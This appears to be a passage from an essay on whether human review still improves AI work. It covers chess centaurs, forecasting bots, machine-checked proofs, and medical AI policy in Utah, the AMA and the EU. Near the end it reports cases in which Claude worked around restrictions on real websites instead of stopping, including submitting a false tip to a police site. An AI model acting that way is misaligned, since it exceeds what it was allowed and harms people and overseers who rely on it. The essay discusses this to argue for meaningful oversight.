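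The rest of the tournament is better evidence for synergy than the amateurs' win. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Only one was a machine playing alone, and a grandmaster with a weaker machine knocked it out.

### What the amateurs added

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and mainly two engines, Fritz and Shredder. For each move they usually picked three candidates or fewer, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then explored different lines of play. When one found something promising, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations.

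They knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain kinds of position, and they knew about the "horizon effect": engines of that time searched a limited number of moves ahead and could miss a consequence just beyond that limit. A person could extend the search past that limit by playing a line forward and running the engine again from the new position.

Preparation mattered as well. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on the server, which gave him a lot of feedback on what engines did well and badly. In the decisive game of the final, he steered Dobrov into an opening he had tested hundreds of times. The 16th move came from a correspondence game he had found months before. At that point the amateurs had more time on their clock than at the start, because the rules added 15 seconds for every move. Later in the game they rejected the move that nearly every engine ranked first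 and played one that forced Dobrov's queen to a worse square.

With this method, the pair often ran out of time in complicated positions before they could decide which line was best, and they nearly lost a game in the quarter-final that way.

Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* measures the quality of moves rather than results. Regan used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to analyse games from all eight tournaments in this series, held from 2005 to 2008, and about as many performances by engines alone from the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often they matched Stockfish's moves, but slightly less than half of the top places when he ranked them by average error size. The engines that did best on average error came from matches with much more thinking time, so letting the engine run longer might have replaced part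 of what a human added in a faster game.

### From a clear lead to none

Even in those years, a 32-processor machine playing alone won a qualifier with 112 entrants, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). But Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, judges that the results from 2005 to 2008 favoured the centaurs overall.

Arno Nickel directed the 2014 tournament, in which 30 invited entrants each played all the others. Before every round, they chose whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play by itself. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs and engines had met 96 times:

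| Engine | Games | Centaur won | Drawn | Engine won | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic, a private engine on powerful hardware | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

A score of 56% corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points. The centaurs played White, and so moved first, in 54 of the 96 games. If they had played White half the time and kept the same results with each colour, their lead would have been about 30 points. Even that lead is uncertain, because two equally strong sides would have split the 37 decisive games at least as unevenly as 24 to 13 about one time in ten. The centaurs only broke even against the engine with the best hardware.

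Twenty of the centaurs' 24 wins came with White. Nickel concludes that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there. People could also decide which variations deserved deeper analysis, compare engines that disagreed and aim for positions that a particular engine played badly.

But people had weaknesses too. They took longer over each move, misread the analysis and entered moves incorrectly, while an engine could keep calculating during its opponent's time. They could also trust the engine too much. In one game between two centaurs, Black's engines rated a winning check and a quieter move about equal. After three and a half minutes he chose the quieter move, which led to a draw. White had noticed the check because his engine, Komodo, was analysing it. In later tests, Stockfish needed about three minutes to find the win, and Houdini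 was only starting to favour Black after 100 minutes.

Intagrand, a centaur team led by Anson Williams of England, still won the tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to the final table in The Week in Chess's *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

The usual evidence that engines had passed centaurs by 2017 is the Ultimate Challenge tournament. An engine named Zor finished first, narrowly ahead of the best centaur, which came third. In *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a forum discussion among participants, Ozymandias calculated ratings after 20 rounds. Zor had 11.5 points and a rating of 2600. Three centaurs had 11 points, and the best of them was rated 2589. A lead of 11 Elo points is worth less than two extra points per hundred games.

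Luck may account for that much. After 12 rounds, Ozymandias pointed out that Zor had met two opponents rated more than 200 points lower, and that the second had repeated the first one's losing line up to move 26. The official records also mislabelled some centaurs as engines and some engines as centaurs. But Ozymandias had discounted many games lost through mouse slips, which only human operators make. Even with that allowance, six of the ten highest-rated entries with at least 15 games were engines and four were centaurs. The tournament is good evidence that people had stopped adding anything measurable, but only weak evidence that they had begun to make play worse.

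### Correspondence chess runs out of wins

Correspondence chess players may use engines and have days for each move, which gives a person the best chance of adding something to the engine's play. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes how that chance shrank.

Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, and Edwards won a North American event in 1996 with nine more wins than losses. As engines grew stronger, Edwards still won games by finding ideas that lay further ahead than they could search. In one game, a book recommended a natural move that left White a pawn ahead, and the engines rated it highly. Edwards saw that the resulting endgame was a draw, and found another move that led to a winning endgame. In 2017 he beat the Russian champion with an opening idea that he calls "human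 inspired and computer confirmed".

Edwards blames the change on engines that use neural networks to evaluate positions. He won the 32nd championship by a margin of just two wins, one of which came from an opponent's clerical error. In another game from that final, he had a four-step plan to provoke a weakness in Black's position. The second step, a Black pawn move, came on move 71. Edwards believed he could force the next step, but that would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which allows a draw under the rules. He thinks slow plans like this may be the main hope left for human players.

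The next final ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records 126 draws and ten wins, all against the former champion A. S. Dronov, who had died during the tournament. Ten players each had one of those wins, drew all their other games, and shared the title. The organisers found only 15 qualified players willing to play in the 34th final, two fewer than they wanted.

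People may still contribute something in a tournament full of draws. Perfect chess may be a draw, and every finalist may now play well enough to reach one, in which case extra skill wouldn't change the score. Any such contribution hardly matters to someone choosing between a centaur and an engine, because a person who simply copied the engine's moves would probably draw too.

### How long did the chess centaur last?

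Human-computer pairs first clearly beat chess engines in a tournament in 2005. Their advantage was small and uncertain by 2014 and undetectable by 2017, so it lasted roughly nine to twelve years. The start date is less certain than the end date because pairs and engines rarely played each other before 2005. Correspondence players kept a small edge somewhat longer, perhaps until about 2020.

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposts a comment in which the essayist Gwern gives a similar figure for chess, "barely a decade". Gwern thinks the period would have been shorter if serious research on computer chess had continued after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. For Go, Gwern estimates a year at most, between AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, in which the program lost one game, and the much stronger version that followed. Gwern's estimate for Go is a judgement about how much a champion could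 have corrected the program's play, and is not based on any tournament between Go centaurs and programs.

Kasparov says that interesting matches between people and machines ended in 2004, after which the machines were too strong. People therefore kept improving engines' play for about ten years after they could no longer beat the engines. Similarly, a professional who scores lower than a model may still have something to add, at least for a time. In chess, the people who added most understood how the engines failed, and some of them were weak players.

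### Forecasters and bots

Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probability of future events, such as a law passing by a certain date. It also runs contests for bots, which are models set up to research questions and submit forecasts unaided. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but 20 points in spring 2025.

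Metaculus normally scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. On that scale, a 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the true outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. A 0.26-point lead is the difference between 50.1% and 50%.

In September 2026, AI also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and machines, which no AI had won before (AFP, 2026, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). This result agrees with the comparison of teams but is weaker evidence, since the winner of a contest with many entrants has usually had some luck.

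Neither of them is a three-way comparison, so they do not show what a professional with a bot would have scored. The correlation of 0.96 that Byun and Wilder measured between GPT-5's forecasting errors and people's suggests that the gain might be small. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces the mean squared error by a share of

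(1 − ρ) / 2

At a correlation of 0.96 that is 2%, and at 0.5 it would be 25%. The high correlation is plausible, since forecasters and bots read much the same news. A forecaster with information that is not online, such as an official who knows how a ministry works, might add much more than the average suggests.

Forecasting also needs people to decide which questions are worth asking and to word them so that everyone will later agree on the answer. The contests don't measure this work, because every entrant gets the same questions.

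### Three ways of working on a proof

The human role differed across three mathematical results of autumn 2026. In one, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided Claude towards a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge set the direction early, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

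Carlo Pagano guided a team of Google DeepMind agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about objects in number theory called class groups (Radar Digital, 2026, *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*).

An internal Anthropic model found faster methods for two standard computing problems, one of which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified the proof, strengthened the result and published it as *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). For a list of n numbers, the time needed falls from about n² to about n^1.9992. With a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, before any extra overhead. Nobody would adopt the method for its speed, but people who know the field can see that the result matters, because researchers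 had assumed no such improvement was possible and had built other results on that assumption.

We can't tell from these cases how much the people added. Nobody ran Claude on the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge, or gave its agents a less expert guide. The cases are also all successes, and people seldom publish attempts in which an expert steered a model into a dead end. Chess and forecasting have a common score for people and machines, but in mathematics it is hard to separate the contribution of a good initial idea from the work that followed.

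### What changes when a computer checks the proof

Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough that a program can check each step. The program accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, definitions or results already proved, regardless of how the proof was found or how persuasive it sounds.

A traditional proof needs expert readers who can follow the argument and notice gaps, and they can miss errors. A proof checker such as Lean catches practically every wrong step (c close to 1 in the formula for human review) and rejects practically no right one (s close to 0), so a person who rechecks the steps afterwards has almost nothing left to correct.

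No person could have checked the first version of the proof, which ran to 17 million lines. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. The Lean community reports in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it certified this version the day after its release. A second version, released five days after the first, had 76,000 lines. Reading it at the same pace would take under three days, though understanding it would take far longer.

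People's remaining job is to check that the computer has proved the right theorem. A program can verify a proof of a badly worded theorem as easily as a proof of the intended one. If a definition leaves out a condition, the formal statement may be much weaker than the conjecture, or even trivial. Reviewers therefore read the final statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions. For a famous conjecture, the statement and definitions are a small part of the whole text, and many people can check them independently.

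The other remaining task is to understand the proof. Lean can certify that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true and whether the method would work elsewhere. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's simplification was this kind of work. Models may eventually do it too, but readers will still have to judge whether an explanation has helped them.

### How closely does professional work resemble these fields?

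A field is easier for machines to master if it has fixed rules, quick and certain feedback and a clear score. A chess engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result. Most professional work is less tidy:

| Field | Rules | Feedback | Score | Can the person know things the machine does not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Fixed | Certain, within hours in most games | Win, draw or loss | No, both see the whole board |
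| Forecasting | Few | Usually certain, after weeks or months | Agreed in advance | Sometimes |
| Machine-checked proof | Fixed | Certain and quick | The proof passes or fails | Mainly about which results matter |
| Diagnosis or legal advice | Partly fixed | Slow, and sometimes it never comes | Often disputed | Often |

Forecasting is a reason not to take comfort from this table. It has few fixed rules and slow feedback, yet bots closed a 20-point gap in about a year. Slow feedback may hold back a person more than a machine. A forecaster waits months to learn from a question, whereas a developer can test a bot on thousands of old questions in a day, provided the bot has not already seen the answers. Hospitals and courts also have large archives of past cases, though the recorded outcome is often a poor guide to whether the decision was right.

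A clear score seems to matter more than fixed rules. Without a clear score, developers find it harder to train a model, and firms find it harder to tell when their staff have stopped improving the model's work. Chess players could tell when they had stopped helping because they kept playing tournaments, but in Epoch AI's test of open-ended work, experts had to grade every answer by hand.

The difference in the table's last column may matter most for a pair. A chess player and an engine have the same evidence, as do a doctor and a model given the same vignette. The player therefore adds nothing once the engine reasons better in every position. If a lawyer knows something about a client that the model doesn't, that knowledge stays useful as the model improves, until someone records it and gives it to the model.

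In the discussion that avturchin started, one commenter objected that nobody can generalise from games with limited options and full information to all human work. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had made that generalisation when centaurs were winning. Both points are fair. The amateurs' victory in 2005 was never good evidence that people and machines would remain partners in medicine or law, and the draws of 2025 don't show when such partnerships will end. But chess does show that a pair that beats the machine alone today can later lose that advantage, even when the people are skilled, well prepared and free to use any tool.

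## How long will human review remain the more reliable arrangement?

On some written medical cases, a model alone has already scored higher than doctors who could overrule it. For most professional work nobody has made that comparison, so any answer about the future relies heavily on forecasts. These are hard to compare because they often merge three different events:

| Event | What decides when it happens | Example |
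|---|---|---|
| Models outdo experts who work alone | The model's ability | Chess engines, by about 2004 |
| Human review stops adding accuracy | How many errors the reviewer corrects and how many right answers they spoil | Chess teams, by about 2017 |
| Institutions let the reviewer go | Law, liability, cost and public trust | Some acne prescriptions in Utah, from October 2026 |

These events may be years apart, as they were in chess, and may happen in a different order. A clinic might drop its reviewer while review still raises accuracy, because the reviewer costs more than the errors do. It might also keep a reviewer who makes the results worse, because the law requires a doctor's signature.

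### The argument for 2030

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser on health policy. They forecast that superior autonomous AI will "likely be ready" for some, maybe many, medical workflows by 2030 (quoted in Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). Hospitals may take longer to start using it.

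The argument has three premises:

1. Models rival or outperform doctors at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic diseases.
2. Where a model alone does better than a doctor alone, adding the doctor makes the results worse than the model's own.
3. Models will keep improving, while doctors who rely on them may lose skill.

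Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from comparisons that leave the pair out. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) report several of them:

| Measure | AI | Physicians | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the patient's complaint, rated favourably | 97% | 50% | 159 simulated consultations with AMIE, Google's medical model |
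| Prescribing appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% | The same consultations |
| Ranking the right diagnosis first | 60% | 15.9% | 377 complex cases for OpenAI's o3, and 302 of them for 20 physicians |
| Median time to reach the best insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days | A trial with diabetes patients who used a voice assistant |

The insulin trial involved real patients, but adjusting the dose of one drug is a much narrower job than diagnosis. Some of the other comparisons put doctors at a disadvantage. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system found the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The tests it ordered also cost 19.1% less per case.

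Emanuel and his co-authors base the second premise partly on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner. They also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

Their selection of evidence is uneven. According to epocrates, they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But most of the AI in the 2024 meta-analysis was even older and was not generative. The premise still holds on average, because the newer pooled results for generative AI show a similar loss. However, the variation in the 2024 results suggests that about a third of pairs would beat a stronger AI.

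In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), Emanuel said that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors of their own, and that their corrections become more likely to be mistakes as the AI improves. The break-even formula supports him. At that accuracy, a reviewer who catches 30% of the model's errors improves the results only if they spoil fewer than one in 3,330 of its right answers. However, no model is known to be that accurate across ordinary medical work, so the example shows how review could stop helping but gives little indication of when that would happen.

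Emanuel and his co-authors make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. The exception fits their second premise and would last only as long as AI remains worse than physicians at reading images. The evidence is already mixed. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 alone did better than the radiologists it advised, though on only 20 cases.

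Two of the four have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. This is a good reason to look closely at which studies they set aside, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### How other doctors answered

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the studies did not take place in real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel agrees that AI needs more testing with real patients. He told Southwick that the lack of rules on regulation, liability and payment tends to hold such testing back.

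Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, agrees with the essay that AI will often outperform doctors when it gets a curated set of facts, and that doctors may then get in the way. But he argues that patients usually don't know which facts matter, so somebody has to draw those facts out. He cites an Oxford study in which models diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople prompted them than when they were given written cases.

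*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who point out that the laypeople in the Oxford study were describing somebody else's case. A participant who read that the patient had the worst headache of their life might tell the model only about a "bad headache", a mistake the patient would be less likely to make. The criticism is fair, although real patients also forget things, play down symptoms and contradict themselves.

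Their best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real patient visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patient and made their own. On average, the physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This answers the objection that AI only does better on tidy written cases, at least for the kinds of complaints people bring to such a service.

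It does not settle whether patients would be healthier. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji says that over decades of work to improve hospitals, better scores on measurable steps often failed to produce better care. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which the model improved the records but, he says, "did not affect" treatment failure. That slightly overstates the result, because the trial could not rule out a useful reduction. The trial also did not test the model alone. His general point still holds, since nearly all the comparisons in the essay score steps such as diagnosis, and few track what happened to the patient.

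Wachter and his critics also disagree about what a doctor is for. Wachter compares doctors to hotel doormen, who do more than open doors, though a hotel may notice this only after replacing them with automatic ones. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. The comparison fits the care of a frightened patient with several illnesses better than it fits a repeat prescription, so both sides may be right about different parts of medicine.

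Some replies were hostile, but Prasad, another physician, wrote that it was "absolutely possible" that AI would make some medical decisions better than most doctors, and better than doctors using AI.

### Forecasts beyond medicine

Other forecasters expect rapid progress across nearly all expert work. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published new estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Its authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

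The forecasting group Sentinel moved its estimated date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

Past progress supports the expectation that models will improve quickly. Margondai and colleagues found that where models have overtaken experts, they have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to at or above it in one to two years. On a set of graduate science questions written in late 2023, specialists scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. About a year later, leading models had passed the specialists.

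But these dates have moved a great deal. Before the AI Futures Project's November update, even its forecaster who expected such an AI researcher soonest gave only even odds of its arrival before 2029. That update moved the forecast by more than a year, and later ones could move it again in either direction. The group's main new evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research, which does not measure how well AI would advise a divorcing couple.

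These forecasts also concern models outdoing experts who work alone. Even if they are correct, human review could keep adding accuracy for some years afterwards, as it did in chess, or it could stop doing so at once.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect its effects on the world to come more slowly, arguing that the pace will depend more on how people and organisations change than on capability. A hospital that gets a better model still has to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and agree with insurers on who pays.

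They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A machine can test a proof or a program but not a strategy memo. If they are right, human review will lose its value first on tasks a computer can check, and people will go on reviewing memos and treatment plans for longer.

The two views are compatible, because the AI Futures Project mainly forecasts capability, while Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan mainly forecast its effects. But they disagree about whether automated AI research would lead quickly to superintelligence. Kapoor and his colleagues take the automation seriously but do not assume it would have that result.

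### From half the time to nearly always

METR, which ran the trials with programmers, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". It estimates how long skilled people need for various tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a chosen rate. Margondai and colleagues report that the horizon for 50% success has doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024.

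A firm could rarely leave a model unsupervised if the model failed half the time. The horizon for 80% success is roughly a quarter as long as the horizon for 50% success, according to an analysis by Ord that Margondai and colleagues cite, and the horizon for near-perfect success is far shorter and much more uncertain.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the AI has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

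2^(−t/h)

For an invented AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours, this gives the following horizons. The last column assumes that they keep doubling every seven months:

| Success rate | Longest task it can do at that rate | Wait until it can do eight-hour tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | None |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes | 11 months |
| 90% | 73 minutes | 19 months |
| 99% | 7 minutes | 3.6 years |
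| 99.9% | 42 seconds | 5.5 years |

In this version, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, slightly longer than the figure from Margondai and colleagues. The waits depend heavily on the pace of progress. If horizons doubled every four months, the wait for 99% reliability would be about two years. The calculation assumes that reliability improves as horizons lengthen. METR's tasks also come mainly from software and research engineering, so the calculation is at best a rough guide to law or medicine.

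Older comparisons also show that the result depends on the length of the job. In one test of AI research tasks, which Margondai and colleagues cite from a 2025 report, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high. Newer models have probably changed how long a job must be before humans do better, but experts may still add the most on work that lasts for days.

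How much reliability a firm needs depends partly on whether it can see failures. A programmer can run the model again when its code fails the tests, so a success rate of 50% may be useful. But a lawyer may not learn that a memo misreads a clause until the other side points it out, so that work needs a higher success rate.

There may also be a period when neither the model alone nor the model with human review is good enough. Suppose a firm will let a model work alone only when it is right 99% of the time, and the firm's reviewers correct 30% of its errors but spoil 2% of its right answers. Their review lowers accuracy once the model is right more than 93.75% of the time. When the model reaches 97%, review lowers that to about 96%, but the model alone still falls short of 99%. To meet its standard, the firm has to make the reviewers better at reviewing, for example by having them overrule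 the model only when they have found outside evidence that it is wrong.

### Reasons for review that do not depend on the average

A person may be worth keeping even if they no longer raise the average score, partly because somebody has to answer for mistakes. In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a brief on liability that assigns responsibility by each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains, developers would answer for what they build, health systems for where they use it, and physicians for the clinical judgement they can "meaningfully exercise".

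A patient can ask a doctor to explain a decision, and a licensing board can examine or discipline the doctor. These are good reasons to make someone accountable, but that person need not review every case. A law could instead make the company pay for any harm its model causes, as it might for a faulty drug.

Another reason to keep human review is that models can make rare, serious errors that short experiments seldom reveal. A single model may serve a whole state, so one blind spot can affect every patient with the same unusual combination of drugs. Doctors have different blind spots, which limits how far any one mistake spreads. But review helps only if the reviewer can recognise the rare case, and a tired reviewer who has approved 9,000 correct prescriptions may miss it.

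A person can also find out things that nobody has recorded. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a comment that an AI renewing prescriptions in Utah cannot measure the blood pressure of a patient who asks for more lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. A pharmacist can take that measurement, but the AI should fairly be compared with how people actually handle renewals, and a doctor who renews a prescription from a short message has not measured anything either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes this comparison when considering whether the AI should have to see the patient's health record from an in-person provider.

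Emanuel told Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during a power cut or a cyberattack. That is a reason for doctors to practise regularly without AI, and reviewing a model's output may not give them that practice.

Finally, a model that acts on its own can do things nobody asked for. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

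In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and other reports. A model's score on a set of questions reveals little about this kind of failure, because the problem is an action rather than a wrong answer. The delay also shows that human oversight helps little if people check the record weeks later. A person who had to approve each submission to an outside website could have stopped the tip before it reached the police.

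### A reviewer who cannot see the errors

All these reasons assume that the reviewer can do something useful. If a reviewer catches none of the model's errors (c = 0), review can at best leave accuracy unchanged. It may still make the hospital feel safer and the public less watchful, and it gives people someone to blame. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls "human-in-the-loop" a "compliance phrase" that appears in healthcare policies and vendors' contracts.

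This is a strong objection to review as many organisations practise it, but it applies only to untested review. A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones among the model's answers, in a test queue that doesn't affect patients. If it plants 50 errors and its doctors catch 15, the best estimate of c is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%. The hospital should also count how many right answers the doctors change, because a team that rejects nearly everything would also catch nearly all the planted errors.

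A reviewer who catches few errors of reasoning may still be able to stop a harmful action if the rules are simple enough. A clerk can refuse a prescription for a drug that is not on an approved list without understanding pharmacology. Software can enforce a rule like that more reliably, so the case for human review is strongest where applying the rule takes judgement and the reviewer has time to use it.

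### How Utah is letting the reviewer go

Utah has gone further than most places in testing prescriptions without a doctor's approval. In January 2026 it agreed to a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic handles routine renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes these renewals as guideline-based administrative work that slows clinics down. The AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it.

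Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). At that rate, the AI and the physician would disagree on 100 of every 10,000 renewals, and the figure does not show which of them was right. They may also both be wrong in some of the cases where they agree.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state about the pilot on 20 April. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, according to the state's reply the next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot was still running in May, so the board that licenses Utah's doctors could not stop the state from relaxing the rules for an AI, at least in the short term.

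In October Utah approved a second step, from renewing prescriptions to starting them. An AI from Nolla Health can prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports a price that starts at $4.99 a month and three stages of review:

| Patients | What a physician does |
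|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a sample every week |

The stages are a sensible way to learn, and they suit a treatment whose mistakes are usually mild, but they can reveal only fairly common errors. If reviewers find no serious mistake in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. A small weekly sample reveals even less. If reviewers check 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate is 1%, they would see no errors in about four weeks out of five.

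Five hundred patients may be enough for acne cream, but they would be far too few for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand. A state that used the same schedule for such a drug would be relying largely on luck.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the Nolla pilot to 12 months unless the parties extend it, and states that it is not an endorsement by the state. Nolla must still obey every law that the agreement does not waive, and patients who are physically harmed can still seek a remedy under those laws. Utah has therefore temporarily suspended some professional rules without declaring the AI as good as a doctor.

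### What the medical associations want

In June 2026 the American Medical Association's delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist and not make decisions by itself. The AMA also opposes insurers replacing a physician's review with AI when they decide whether to pay for care. The American College of Physicians similarly holds that AI should complement clinicians' decisions and not replace them.

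John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Owens that he doesn't think people with chest pain would want a model to treat them in an emergency department. Many patients would agree, but their preference doesn't show which arrangement is more accurate. In a framework published with the Digital Medicine Society in August, the AMA says physicians remain responsible for weighing evidence and risk against each patient's circumstances and goals.

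The association's framework of 13 October left more room for AI to act than its position in June, when it insisted on an assistive tool. The framework covers AI that takes over clinical functions and says that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". It uses the word "licensure", which a footnote says means permission for a system to work in a defined role, not a licence to practise medicine. Even so, a system could in principle earn a role in which no physician approves each decision.

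A model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, would go much further. It would license a company as a healthcare provider that can diagnose and prescribe through AI, without requiring a person to supervise each case. According to Nonalgorithmic, a new applicant would receive a two-year provisional licence, then a full licence if its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state did not decide within 90 days, the provisional licence would take effect automatically, based on the company's sworn statement.

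The test of a prudent human provider is reasonable and matches the first event in this section's table. A model that passes has caught up with a human working alone, but it may still do worse than a doctor who uses it, so relying on the test could remove a reviewer who was still preventing errors. The automatic licence is harder to defend, because a company could start treating patients before anyone had checked its evidence.

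Idaho and Iowa lawmakers introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2026, and neither state passed one. Both the traditional professions and AI companies have money at stake. The bill includes a warning against protecting the professions' economic interests, and Nonalgorithmic points out that the bill's cap on some damages serves the interests of AI companies.

In January the US Food and Drug Administration also relaxed its requirements for software that supports clinical decisions. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warns that many generative tools that suggest diagnoses could now reach clinics without the agency's review. Owens reports that in August the agency published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices in a similar way to how physicians are assessed. It was still largely unsettled who would be liable for such a device's errors and who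 would pay for the care it provides.

Public attitudes may prolong human review even where the evidence favours ending it. Emanuel concedes that people tend to forgive "death by human" more readily than death by machine. If patients will accept only a machine that is much safer than a doctor, institutions may keep the doctor's review for years after it has stopped helping.

### The European duty of oversight

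The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override the output or stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

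The duty does not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the duty will take effect at about the time models surpass the people meant to oversee them.

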